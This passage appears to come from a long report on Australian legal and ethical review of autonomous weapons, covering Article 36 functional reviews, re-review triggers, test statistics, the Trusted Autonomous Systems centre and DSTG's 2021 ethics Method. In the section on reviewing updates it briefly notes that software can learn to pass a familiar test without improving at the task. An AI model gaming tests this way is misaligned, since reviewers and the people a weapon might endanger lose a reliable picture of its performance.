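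3. They describe where and how the ADF will use the munition: by day, in dry weather, in open country or near buildings.
4. They obtain the performance data, which here show that the camera does much better on open ground than among buildings.
5. They assess the legal risk in each setting. The results may support use in open country and rule out use in a town.
6. They decide what human control the munition needs to be lawful there, for example a crew that watches the video and can recall it.
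7. They confirm who is responsible for the launch, the recall and the settings.
8. They record anything about reliability, predictability or explanation that adds legal risk. Perhaps the camera misses white vans more often than dark ones, and the engineers do not know why.

Testers support this work with scenarios that vary the terrain, the weather and the tactical situation. The scenarios have to match the weapon's expected use, or testers can't use a good result to predict how the weapon will perform in a real operation.

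The sixth item bears on the wider argument about human control. Australia opposes a general rule that a person must supervise every attack, but under a functional review its lawyers could require supervision for a particular weapon in a particular setting if the software is not good enough without it. The need for human control would then depend on how well the weapon performs, and better software could reduce that need.

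A functional review cannot make every legal judgement suitable for a machine. Sanders wants Australia to decide which rules depend too heavily on context for software to apply, and which decisions a person must make in real time. Proportionality is the obvious candidate. Destroying the radar might be worth a great deal an hour before an air raid and very little after the raid has been cancelled, but the munition's sensors would detect the same radar in both cases. The engineers could not learn the military value of the strike by measuring how well the camera detects vehicles.

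In March 2024, Copeland said that Defence would try out the functional step over the following 12 to 24 months. Australia has also discussed the approach with other governments at expert meetings, which the ADF held in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024. Copeland chaired the 2024 meeting, which government and outside experts from eight states attended (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024). A third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, aimed to improve how states carry out these reviews (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

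### Reviewing the weapon again

Copeland also proposes spreading the review over the weapon's life, in three stages. In the first, the informative stage, lawyers explain to designers which legal obligations the weapon will have to meet. Engineers then know to include a radio, for example, if the law requires a crew to be able to stop an attack. The determinative stage includes the traditional steps and is the formal decision on legality before the ADF uses the weapon in conflict. In the governance stage, lawyers monitor whether the weapon remains lawful while it is in use.

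The governance stage needs a rule for when monitoring should lead to a new review. The 2020 order required a new review for a "materially modified" weapon, which partly answered the question that the nine stages leave open about retrained software. But "materially" could mean several things. A visible change such as a longer wing may make no legal difference, while altering a few numbers in a neural network may change which vehicles it recognises, even though nothing looks different from outside.

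Some European procedures offer a partial solution. In Belgium, new information that might affect the legal advice can reopen a case, even if nobody has altered the weapon. The Netherlands can make a later review a condition of approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen described both procedures in 2017, so neither was designed for today's AI, but both would suit software that changes often.

Australian lawyers could combine them by listing the triggers in the original approval. For the munition, they might allow engineers to add a radar signature if the new version passes a fixed set of tests, but require a full review if anyone retrains the camera. They might also make the approval expire after one year. The engineers facing tyre-covered tanks would then know whether they could load an update that night. The tests would need regular additions, since software can learn to pass a familiar test without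 getting better at the task.

A weapon that learns during an operation would be harder to review. Nobody orders the modification, so there is no decision to trigger a legal review, and two munitions from the same batch might come to behave differently. The ADF could avoid the problem by freezing the software before each mission and treating anything learned since the last review as an update. This would lose some of the benefit of learning, but the crew would launch a version that someone had assessed.

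The legal duty to repeat reviews is less settled than the practical case for it, because Article 36 covers only "new" weapons. Goussac and Liivoja find another basis in Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war. It is not limited to new weapons or to the period before their use, so they consider it a more natural basis for reviewing software that changes in service. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires states to review weapons before fielding them, but sees a narrower duty than the one in Article 36, since it does not apply to the study and development of a weapon and covers only the law of war. Both readings are compatible with a duty to repeat reviews, because using a weapon in battle after an update that might have made it unlawful, without reviewing it again, would be hard to reconcile with ensuring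 respect for the law.

Time pressure will make repeated reviews harder. In the Australian Army Journal's 2026 special issue on military AI, the editors Assaad, Dorsey and Renic note growing calls for middle powers such as Australia to innovate faster and "compress regulatory processes". They reject the idea that a worsening security situation justifies abandoning legal and safety considerations. The issue includes an article by Copeland on the role of Article 36 reviews across the life of a military AI system, and one by Liivoja on predictability in the governance of autonomous weapons. In 2025, Goussac and Liivoja recommended that states creating faster ways to buy AI set fixed points for legal reviews, so that project teams do not try to fit them in at the end.

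### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that the munition's software has to tell a military radar from a civilian weather radar, and that it makes no mistakes in 300 tests. The lawyers still cannot conclude that it never will. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct answers would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. A perfect run would therefore be unlikely at that error rate, and even less likely at any higher one.

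This gives a simple way to calculate what a perfect run can support. Let *n* be the number of trials and *p* the error rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound. The true error rate may be far lower, but the tests do not show that.

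| Trials without a mistake | Upper bound on the error rate | Expected mistakes in 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% | 50 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 |

Supporting a claim that is ten times as strict takes ten times as much testing. One error in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back below 1 per cent. The munition's camera missed 3 vehicles in 100 trials on open ground, so the upper bound on its miss rate there is about 7.6 per cent.

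The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Pointing the sensor at the same radar 300 times in one afternoon is closer to repeating one trial than to running 300 independent ones. The trials also have to resemble the places where the ADF will use the weapon. If testers divided 300 trials equally among desert, farmland, forest, coast and town, the 60 trials in each would support only "below 5 per cent" for that setting. To support "below 1 per cent" in all five, they would need 1,500 trials without a mistake.

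Live testing on that scale may be unaffordable, and testing a munition that destroys itself could use up more weapons than the ADF planned to buy. Testers can run recorded signals through the software thousands of times at little cost, but the results are only as representative as the recordings. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin considered the expense a strong reason for states to cooperate and share information. An ally's results could help Australia if the ally tested the same version of the software in similar terrain.

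Software updates add to the work of testing. After engineers retrain the recogniser, the 300 correct answers are results from an earlier version. The testers might be able to show that the change did not affect some functions, and keep the old results for those. Otherwise they have to start again, which gives project teams a reason to argue that a modification was not "material".

No treaty specifies whether an error rate of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent is good enough, and the choice cannot be made on statistics alone. Someone must choose both the acceptable error rate and the confidence level. At 99 per cent confidence instead of 95, the testers would need about 460 trials without an error to support a rate below 1 per cent. Defence could require the software to do at least as well as a trained crew, but it would then have to measure how often crews make the same mistake under the same conditions.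 It would also have to decide whether matching people is enough when a software fault might affect every munition at once.

According to Sanders, weapons reviewers have hardly explored what level of legal risk is acceptable. There is a good case for a minister or service chief to set that level openly before testing begins, because it would then be harder to lower the standard for a weapon that had just failed a test.

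### Objections to relying on national reviews

Each state reviews its own weapons, and in Australia the reviewing lawyers work for the same department that is seeking to buy the weapon. Goussac and Liivoja recount that some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons during the negotiations on Additional Protocol I, but the proposal did not attract wide support. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

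Defence has its own reasons to want an honest review. A weapon that hits the wrong targets is less effective, and commanders need to know its limits because, as Devitt and Copeland point out, international law can hold individuals criminally responsible as well as states. These incentives are strongest when a fault is easy to find, and weaker for a rare software error that might not appear until years after the reviewers and project managers have moved to other jobs. Article 36 does not prevent Australia from asking an independent lawyer or engineer with a security clearance to check a sample of reviews.

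Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder. An enemy might learn from a published finding which disguise would fool a sensor, and Goussac and Liivoja accept that states have legitimate reasons to withhold both the outcomes and the technical details. They think reviews can still build confidence if states explain how they conduct them, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards. Australia has done much of this by publishing its guide and holding the expert meetings. Publishing its performance standards would go further and reveal less than publishing test results. Without those standards, another government can read the whole procedure and still not know whether Australia would accept one mistake in a hundred or one in a thousand.

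More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 review new weapons. Others may do so without announcing it. Among states outside the protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even though it has not joined the protocol. The low numbers weaken the argument that reviews could take the place of new international rules, since most governments do not appear to conduct them.

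National reviews must also cover weapons that several countries develop together. The Army Journal's editors mention AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, as a source of differing legal requirements and assurance standards. Australia might have to restrict a jointly developed weapon that the United States could use more freely. Australian lawyers would also need test data from companies and governments that have their own secrecy rules.

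Some critics consider reviews useful but doubt that they are enough. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) welcomed efforts to improve reviews and share procedures, but considered national reviews an insufficient response to autonomous weapons. Ten years later, Goussac and Liivoja also called reviews "essential but insufficient". Their judgement carries particular weight because both helped write the report on Australia's 2024 expert meeting and support the kind of functional review the ADF has been trying out.

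Their main reason is that a review applies existing law and cannot create a shared view of what the law should be. Suppose two countries consider buying the same munition, which has no radio, so nobody can recall it after launch. One country's lawyers approve it for use in empty desert, while the other's reject it because they think the duty to take precautions requires a crew that can intervene. Both countries have carried out an Article 36 review, but they still disagree about human control. Jevglevskaja likewise finds in *International Law and Weapons Review* that the limits of Article 36 depend on how states choose to interpret it.

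Goussac and Liivoja add that countries would need national reviews to put any new international rules into effect. If governments agreed that a crew must always be able to recall an autonomous weapon, Australian lawyers could apply that rule at the second step of their procedure, where they already check for treaty bans and restrictions. The munition without a radio would fail this step because its crew could not recall it, no matter how well its software had performed in testing.

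## The Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre

In 2018, Defence set up a research company called Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) to develop autonomous machines that the ADF could rely on, and to help Australian companies build them. Many of its projects, including driverless armoured vehicles, machines that clear sea mines, and high-altitude balloons, had nothing to do with attacking targets. But as with autonomous weapons, people needed a way to know what these machines would do when nobody was steering them. Lawyers who review an autonomous weapon depend on engineers to tell them what its software will do.

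### How Defence set up the centre

TAS was Australia's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre. Since 1990, Australia has had civilian Cooperative Research Centres, which bring companies, universities and public laboratories together to work on a shared problem for a limited time. *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, a guide from DST Group (DSTG), describes how to create a military one. Defence picks the research field, and a minister names a chair, who recruits founding members and writes a plan. If the minister approves the plan, the members form a company, which signs a grant agreement with the government and then chooses its projects. A business must lead each project, while universities and public laboratories contribute research. The business generally owns the resulting intellectual property, but Defence can use it for research without paying royalties.

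The Next Generation Technologies Fund, a ten-year Defence fund for new military technology, offered TAS up to $50 million over seven years. The Queensland government matched this with $50 million in cash and in-kind support. The Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020), the official record of the grant, lists a slightly shorter term, from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024, and a value of $55 million including tax.

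The centre's founding members were two military equipment makers, BAE Systems Australia and DefendTex, along with RMIT University in Melbourne and DSTG, which represented Defence. Australian Defence Magazine reported that the chair, Jim McDowell, developed the plan with an expert panel that included Ian Chubb, a former Chief Scientist of Australia. The centre formally launched at a robotics conference in Brisbane on 22 May 2018, according to the trade magazine ADBR. Its first three projects were already settled, with BAE Systems leading the land project, Thales Australia the maritime project and Lockheed Martin the air project.

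### What the projects built and found

In the presentation *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, Jason Scholz (2021), then chief executive of TAS, described the centre's purpose as advancing the technology "so the ADF can fight and win". Scholz wanted machines that were "smart, small and many" to work alongside the few large platforms Australia already had. Vine had made a similar argument for the ADF a year earlier. By then TAS had 14 projects and ran two "common-good activities" that served all of them. One covered ethics and law, and the other covered assurance, which means producing evidence that a system is safe and does what its makers claim.

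The land project became TAGVIEW, short for Trusted Autonomous Ground Vehicles in Electronic Warfare. Over four years, BAE Systems worked with DSTG and the universities of Melbourne and Adelaide on software that lets several uncrewed vehicles carry out a mission together while detecting and avoiding threats. The software uses cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to sense the ground ahead and plan a route. The team installed it on M113s, tracked armoured vehicles that can drive with or without a crew, and tested them in planned moves, supply runs and sweep searches.

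Army Recognition's *BAE Systems Australia and Trusted Autonomous Systems to supply Australian Army* quotes people from BAE Systems, TAS, the Army, DSTG and both universities praising the project. It does not give the distance the vehicles covered, how often a person had to take over, or how many obstacles the software missed. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell how long an M113 could drive itself. EX2's *BAE Systems Australia and TAS DCRC complete UGV research program* described the work as a step closer to a capability for the Army, which is more cautious than Army Recognition's headline. The vehicles stayed in use, and a photo caption in McHerron's *More than just uncrewed* (2026) records that autonomous M113s took part in the military exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025 and will probably do so again in 2027. McHerron adds that fully autonomous capabilities "remain elusive".

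In another project, Boeing developed software for a team of uncrewed surveillance vehicles. The operator would give the team a task and leave the vehicles to work out how to carry it out, including how to respond if part of it failed or a threat appeared. Engineers built a simulated copy of the environment and used it to train the software to recognise targets. They then tested the software with real components connected to the simulation, and finally ran the whole system in the real world. Scholz called the demonstration successful but listed several jobs still to do, including speeding up the training of the recognition software, which took too long for real operations.

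Thales Australia led a $15 million project on clearing mines from the approaches to a beach, so that divers would not have to. For the project, a Flinders University team built a tracked vehicle that crawls along the seabed through surf. The team's leader, Karl Sammut, told Innovation Places that the "holy grail" was one operator looking after a team of vehicles. But communication under water is very slow, so the operator cannot step in quickly when a vehicle gets into trouble. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), researchers on a separate TAS-supported project to coordinate several robots still had to find out how to manage more robots and more complex missions, and how to keep communications working in real conditions.

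The project most directly relevant to human control of weapons was "common control", a proposed way for commanders to direct many kinds of machine through one system. Scholz told Laird (2021), in *The Eco-System for Next Generation Autonomous Systems*, that a person would state a goal, the machines would report what they could do, and the two sides would form an electronic agreement. Machines could then subcontract parts of the job to other machines as the battle changed. Scholz's sample orders included "engage approaching fighter" and "I authorise immediate fire on that surface target".

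The second order contains a human decision about a particular target. The first also identifies a target, but could let the machines select which of them attacks, and how. A commander might then approve an attack without knowing which machine would carry it out, or what limits testers had placed on that machine. The common control system would therefore need to store those limits and apply them whenever one machine handed a job to another.

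### What "trusted" meant

Defence was using the word "trusted" before TAS existed. At a 2016 symposium, the Chief Defence Scientist asked where all the autonomous systems in military operations were. DST Group (2016) answered in slides that military environments are complex and contested, and that the consequences of an error were unacceptably severe. One example was Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone that Germany cancelled in 2013 because nobody could verify that it was safe to fly among commercial aircraft.

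Trust therefore depended first on evidence that machines worked reliably outside a controlled site. Mining companies already ran autonomous machines, but a mine's owner can fence off the site and decide what moves inside it. TAS wanted machines that never needed a human pilot. A machine in trouble would signal for help and switch to a safe mode if none came. The right safe mode depends on the machine and the place. A supply truck can usually stop, but a boat that stops in a shipping lane is a hazard. A weapon in safe mode should presumably not attack anything, as in Vine's example of an armed aircraft that holds fire when it loses its radio link.

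Operators also need to understand accurately what the machine cannot do, so that they trust it neither too little nor too much. Researchers could measure this understanding by asking operators before each trial whether the vehicle will get past a certain ditch, then comparing their predictions with what happens. Neither Army Recognition's account of TAGVIEW nor a long 2024 article on TAS in Defence Connect mentions such a result, so it is unclear how well the people who worked with these machines understood their limits.

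The last element was a regulator's approval. In Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles*, a TAS team that helped companies obtain this approval said that gaining trust required well-tailored rules, an agreed method of assurance and "support from the regulator". Glen Schafer, who later became chief executive, told Defence Connect that without trust, a new technology lacks the "social licence" it needs for users to accept it.

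Schafer was talking about people's attitudes, whereas reliability is a property of the machine. A good demonstration or brochure might make people more confident in a machine without making it more dependable. Vine's word, "trustworthiness", is therefore the better term when the machine is armed.

### Approval for uncrewed vessels and aircraft

Most rules for ships assume a crew on board. For instance, they cover how many people must be on watch and what safety equipment the vessel must carry for them. An uncrewed boat does not need lifejackets, but it does need another way to keep a lookout. *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (2024) argues that uncrewed vessels need new standards for the risks of having nobody aboard.

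Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) wrote an Australian Code of Practice, first published in April 2022, for the design, construction, survey and operation of autonomous and remotely operated vessels. TAS describes the code as a voluntary standard that companies can use to demonstrate compliance when they apply to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) for permission to operate. TAS also built a website, the RAS-Gateway, to help operators find their way through the regulations. According to Advance Queensland, a state government program that supported the website, it includes a tool for finding out which rules apply to a vessel and another that explains the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

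Rachel Horne, a maritime lawyer who led the assurance work, also made TAS's case to a government review of vessel safety law, in *Submission in response to the Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety* (Horne, 2022). She presented these tools as a way to bridge a gap in the regulations and give owners more certainty. The gap remains, and AMSA is applying its existing rules more flexibly while it works on options for a new framework. Its policy is to treat each uncrewed vessel according to the risks of its operation, with a "light regulatory touch" where those risks are low enough.

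Events on the water gave companies practice in getting permission to operate. AMSA and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority had to approve the operations at a 2022 showcase of uncrewed boats, according to YachtHub's *Uncrewed Boats Put To Test In Australian First*.

For uncrewed aircraft, the main obstacle is other traffic. Without a pilot on board to see other planes and turn away, they need sensors and software to do the same job, known as "detect and avoid". In 2021, Scholz listed work to demonstrate this safely at a Queensland test range, involving the Australian and American aviation regulators. The outcome is harder to trace than that of the maritime work. Schafer's 2024 list of TAS's common-good products included the vessel code but no equivalent for aircraft. The balloon project partly avoided the problem by flying at 50,000 to 70,000 feet, above most crewed aircraft, though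 a balloon still has to climb through the traffic below.

A civilian regulator can assess only some of the risks of an autonomous weapon. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) can decide whether an armed boat is likely to collide with a ferry, but Defence's own testers and lawyers have to decide whether the boat's software can tell a warship from a fishing boat reliably enough to attack.

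### Promoting autonomy and writing its ethics guidance

TAS's stated aims included speeding up the deployment of autonomous systems, teaching people about the ethical and legal issues they raise, and helping to "advocate and form national policy and regulations". It treated its ethical and legal support as a selling point. *Smart, Small & Many*, its one-page brochure for industry, lists only this support under "Discriminators", a marketing term for what sets a supplier apart.

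TAS's ethics work included contributions to the 2021 Method, which grew out of a 2019 workshop, and a later "Responsible AI for Defence" toolkit. *Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre*, a page on the Australian Army's professional development website, The Cove, introduces TAS as a developer of the "most advanced autonomous and robotic technology" and recommends its videos on ethical AI.

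Having the same organisation do both jobs lets ethicists and lawyers work beside engineers, so they can influence a design early and learn which requirements are practical. The drawback is that TAS needed projects to go ahead, and some of its members sold the machines. If TAS had advised companies to abandon a type of system, it would have lost work. Nothing in the public record suggests that it softened its advice for this reason, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it had.

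For vessels, AMSA provides a check because it can reject an application that follows the code. Military AI has no such outside regulator. Defence funded TAS and sponsored projects, and it also buys the finished equipment and reviews its legality. DSTG's program rules required an external evaluation of each centre but did not mention a separate review of any guidance a centre wrote.

### How successful was it?

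Schafer told Defence Connect in 2024 that TAS had been "a great success". By then it had delivered 23 projects and the two common-good activities. Six of the projects and one activity had used the Next Generation Technologies Fund's $50 million, which the article says brought "a significant return", without giving a figure. In an earlier presentation, Scholz had claimed total commitments of more than $250 million, without breaking the figure down. That is at least two and a half times what the federal and Queensland governments had originally promised between them. The money partners commit to research reflects their interest, but it is weak evidence of how well the machines work.

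Scholz also reported a successful external review by a team led by Ian Chubb. Chubb had the expertise, but he had also sat on the panel that helped plan the centre. Neither Defence nor TAS appears to have published the review, so it adds little to Scholz's account.

Adoption is better evidence, because a customer has to decide that a product is worth using. TAS funded a small company, Consunet, to write software that allocates radio frequencies when many users or enemy jamming crowd the spectrum. According to Defence Connect, this software is going into AIR 6500, a large ADF project to coordinate air defence. A Lockheed Martin engineer praised Consunet's contribution. Lockheed Martin may be biased, because it led TAS's first air project, in which Consunet took part, but it also had reason to keep poor software out of a major contract. The M113s' return for Talisman Sabre likewise suggests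 that the Army found them useful enough to keep trying them out.

TAS made less visible progress on its wider aims, such as creating an environment in which Australian industry could supply complex autonomous systems. Eighteen months after the grant ended, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, was still urging Defence and industry in *Aligning for advantage* (2025) to establish an "ecosystem for autonomous capabilities". Testing also remains a problem. In *Embracing autonomy in the land domain*, Ferguson (2026) writes that plenty of autonomous systems are on the market and asks how anyone can validate them and make them work together.

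### What happened after the grant ended

The grant's term ended on 30 June 2024. The program allowed one extension of up to three years, but the public grant record, which Defence last updated in 2020, does not show one. Neither Defence nor TAS appears to have announced a closure or named a successor.

The company itself continued, but its name no longer refers to a research centre. Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)* gives its former name as Defence CRC TAS Limited. Defence IQ's *Glen Schafer* still listed Schafer as chief executive for a November 2025 conference that included a panel on ethical AI. In AIDN's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited*, an industry directory entry, the company offers "one-to-many robot command" for military and civilian customers. This resembles the common control project and suggests that TAS now sells technology as well as arranging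 for others to develop it.

Defence has remained a customer. Stoago's *What does DEFENCE CRC TAS LIMITED do for the Australian Government?*, an automated summary of government contracts, counts 26 Defence contracts worth $48.2 million since 2020, including four worth $4.8 million in 2025. Defence awarded all of them by limited tender, approaching chosen suppliers instead of opening the work to everyone. These totals may contain errors, but they fit the other signs that TAS kept operating after its grant ended.

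Most of the intellectual property should now belong to the companies that led the projects. Defence's free licence covers research, so Defence would probably have to buy or license a product such as TAGVIEW before using it in operations. The vessel code and the toolkit were public, and Schafer called them part of TAS's "legacy", but it is not clear who will keep them up to date. Horne, who knows the technology well and had until recently been making the industry's case, moved to the office that regulates the seaworthiness of Defence's own vessels. Horne and colleagues (2024) advised Defence regulators to proactively enable tests, trials and operations of autonomous vessels.

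No single centre has taken over TAS's role in funding research. The Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* lists autonomous systems among six priorities. EX2's *Defence launches the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* notes that the 2024 strategy called this priority "Trusted Autonomy". The change of name may not mean much, because, according to Information Age, the new strategy still calls for "sophisticated and trusted autonomy" and includes work on certifying AI software.

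Funding now comes through several channels. The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), Defence's innovation agency, awards grants to companies and universities. ASCA's *Decision Advantage* lists grants of roughly $2 million to $3 million each for one research theme. The Army also has two autonomy programs of its own. At a July 2026 briefing published by the Australian Army Research Centre (2026), an Army speaker said that a separate office for integrating robots was therefore "not necessarily fit for purpose anymore". That office had supported some of TAS's later work.

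The closest thing to the old model is a new type of partnership called a Defence Research Centre, which also brings together Defence, industry and universities. The Department of Defence (2026) announced in August that it would hold a competition to choose an organisation to run the first centre, which will study the supply and use of energy in military operations.

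## The 2021 method for ethical AI in Defence

In early 2021, Defence had no official ethics policy for AI. That February, DSTG released *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report that gives project teams questions to ask about an AI system and three documents to fill in as they build it. The aim was to find ethical problems during design, while engineers can still fix them cheaply. The Method grew out of a 2019 workshop that DSTG organised with TAS and Plan Jericho, an Air Force innovation program.

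According to a notice on its cover, the Method reports participants' views and is not an official position of Defence. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) called the suggestions "a starting point" when it announced the release. Nobody had to follow them, so their influence depended on whether project teams found them useful or Defence wrote them into contracts.

### The Canberra workshop

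The workshop ran from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations. They included military officers, government lawyers, philosophers, ICRC staff and people from weapons manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales. Participants sat at eight tables, each considering a different area of military AI, such as applying force, supplying troops or managing personnel. DSTG left command off the list because it overlaps with all the other areas. It conceded this was "somewhat controversial", since AI may affect command more than anything else.

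Participants posted "hypotheses" on an online platform called BetterBeliefs. A hypothesis was a simple claim about what people ought to do, may do or must not do, which a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers' practice example was that dogs ought to be the only companion animals allowed in an aircraft cabin. They encouraged people to post claims they doubted, or even rejected, and to add links to evidence for or against. Other participants rated the evidence and voted on the claims. The organisers posted some initial claims adapted from an ethics guide by the engineering association IEEE.

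Only 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. That is an average of about 11 votes and fewer than three pieces of evidence per hypothesis. DSTG then kept the hypotheses that passed four thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | Above 7 | The amount and rated quality of supporting evidence, offset by refuting evidence |
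| Degree of belief | Above 0.8 | The share of voters who agreed |
| Items of evidence | More than 2 | Links that participants added |
| Contributors | More than 11 | Different people who took part |

A hypothesis that passed was a reasonable candidate for further study, because it had support beyond a few enthusiasts and somebody had looked for evidence. It could still be false, since the evidence ranged from peer-reviewed papers to blog posts and Wikipedia articles, and other participants rated it. The number of voters was also small. If 12 people voted on a hypothesis, 10 votes in favour were enough for it to pass. Even if those 12 had been a random sample of everyone interested in military AI, the true level of support could have been anywhere from about 55 to 95 per cent.

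The thresholds also favoured uncontroversial claims. If someone had posted "A machine must never attack a person without human approval", and half the voters had disagreed and supplied good evidence, the claim would have failed the belief threshold and the opposing evidence would have moved its weight towards zero. Yet few questions in military AI matter more. This filtering helps to find common ground, but a policy also has to settle the disputes that the filtering excludes.

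DSTG called the data "patchy" and recommended more workshops. The organisers combined the hypotheses that survived the votes with existing ethical frameworks and further consultation with DSTG, the ADF and TAS, so the final topics also reflect the judgement of the bodies that ran the workshop.

Kate Devitt, the Method's lead author and one of the organisers, had a commercial interest in BetterBeliefs. She had helped design the platform at the Queensland University of Technology, which owned the intellectual property, and was chief executive of a company that had obtained a licence to it a month before the workshop. An appendix to the Method discloses this and adds that Defence used the platform free of charge, with approval from a DSTG official. Nothing suggests that the arrangement affected the results, though a prominent use by Defence could help the company find customers.

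### Five questions and twenty topics

The organisers grouped the topics under five "facets" of ethical AI, each with its own question.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command; education |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Authority pathway (software that takes a user through the required steps); data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; test and evaluation |
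| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability; explainability |

On responsibility, DSTG is concerned that commanders may be held accountable for systems they do not understand. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. DSTG borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for the failure of a much larger system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an operator who approves a wrongly labelled target after ten seconds' thought may look careless even if the main fault lies in training data that someone else chose years earlier.

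Under the governance facet, DSTG reprints the nine stages of the system of control and discusses some more technical problems, including what an AI system's "confidence" means. Software trained to recognise tanks, trucks and buses might label a combine harvester a tank with 95 per cent confidence, because a tank is the closest match among its categories. DSTG therefore wants one figure for the software's confidence in its label and another for how likely it is that the object belongs to any category in the model. Engineers have to obtain the second figure separately, because a neural network's standard output does not provide it.

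DSTG divides trust into competence and integrity. People may rely on a map app because it is accurate but distrust the company that collects their location. A machine can be competent but has no integrity of its own, so that part of trust concerns the people and organisations behind it. The trust facet therefore covers supply chains and the treatment of ADF members' personal data. For example, software could identify who had complained in an anonymous staff survey by comparing the responses with personnel records.

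Traceability means keeping enough records to "rewind" a decision after something goes wrong. DSTG proposes that Defence record a system's training data, models and actions in a form that auditors can understand.

The law facet is surprisingly short. It has no separate topic for proportionality or precautions in attack, although both are central to the legality of any strike. Article 36 reviews partly cover them, but a project team that worked only from the list of topics could overlook them.

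### Why the Method asks questions

By 2021, many ethical principles for AI already existed. The Australian government had published eight for civilian use in 2019, and the United States had adopted five for its military in 2020. Workshop participants noted that such principles differed in type and justification and could contradict each other. For example, transparency is a reason to disclose how a targeting system works, while security is a reason to keep it secret. A list with both gives no guidance on which should prevail. DSTG decided to offer questions that a team could answer for its own system.

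This makes the Method adaptable. The same five questions apply to a missile and to software that recommends promotions, though the answers should be very different. The disadvantage is that a team can comply with the Method by giving poor answers. One of the American principles requires that people or an automatic function be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. A reviewer could use it to reject a munition that had neither a recall radio nor an automatic abort. The Method's question "How is AI controlled?" gives the reviewer no such grounds, since "by choosing where to launch it" is also an answer. Like the nine stages, the Method sets no minimum level of performance or control.

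### The three tools

The organisers turned the facets into three documents of increasing length. The shortest is a checklist, which asks a team to:

1. describe the military setting in which people will use the AI
2. explain what types of decision it will support
3. explain how it will work with its operators, and what will prevent misuse
4. name the ethical frameworks the team is using
5. bring in experts in fields such as law, ethics and human factors
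6. test the system with suitable methods.

The second tool, the risk matrix, is a table with a row for each project activity and eight columns. The table below shows one row vertically, with DSTG's sample entries next to invented ones for the radar-hunting munition, whose camera might miss white vans more often than dark ones.

| Column | DSTG's sample | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
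| Activity | "AI project activity" | Train the camera to detect civilian vehicles |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | Safety: the camera often misses white vans |
| Risk | High | High |
| Actions | Evaluate the bias and correct it | Add pictures of white vans, retrain the software and run 300 new trials |
| Timeline | First two quarters | By 30 June |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders | No misses in 300 trials, which supports a miss rate below about 1 per cent |
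| Assignee | "Stakeholder #1" | Head of the camera team |
| Status | 50 per cent complete | Software retrained; 120 trials completed without a miss |

The matrix makes a named person responsible for a specific job with a deadline. If the camera still misses white vans in July, a project manager knows whom to ask, and an investigator can later find out who knew about the problem.

The "risk" column has a serious flaw, however. Under the instructions, teams record the risk "to the project objectives" if they do nothing, and the sample outcome is more support from stakeholders. A camera that misses white vans might not threaten the project's budget or delivery date, so a team that followed the instructions literally could rate the risk as low even though the people in the vans would be in danger. Separate columns for risk to people and risk to the project would fix this.

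The third tool is for projects whose ethical risk exceeds "a certain threshold". The contractor would write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), following instructions that DSTG drafted as a "data item description". Defence already uses these forms to specify the contents of documents it requires from contractors. The Australian Department of Defence's *Growth Program Report* (2020), for example, specifies how a contractor should report on technology changes over a system's life. The LEAPP draft has the same layout and numbering style, so contract managers could add it to a contract without inventing a new procedure.

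In a LEAPP, the contractor would describe the decisions the AI makes or supports, the safeguards against misuse and the experts who advised on the design. It would state which design milestones will include legal and ethical tests and how it will supervise subcontractors. It would also have to explain how it answers the five facet questions. Defence would use the plan to track the contractor's progress and prepare for the Article 36 review.

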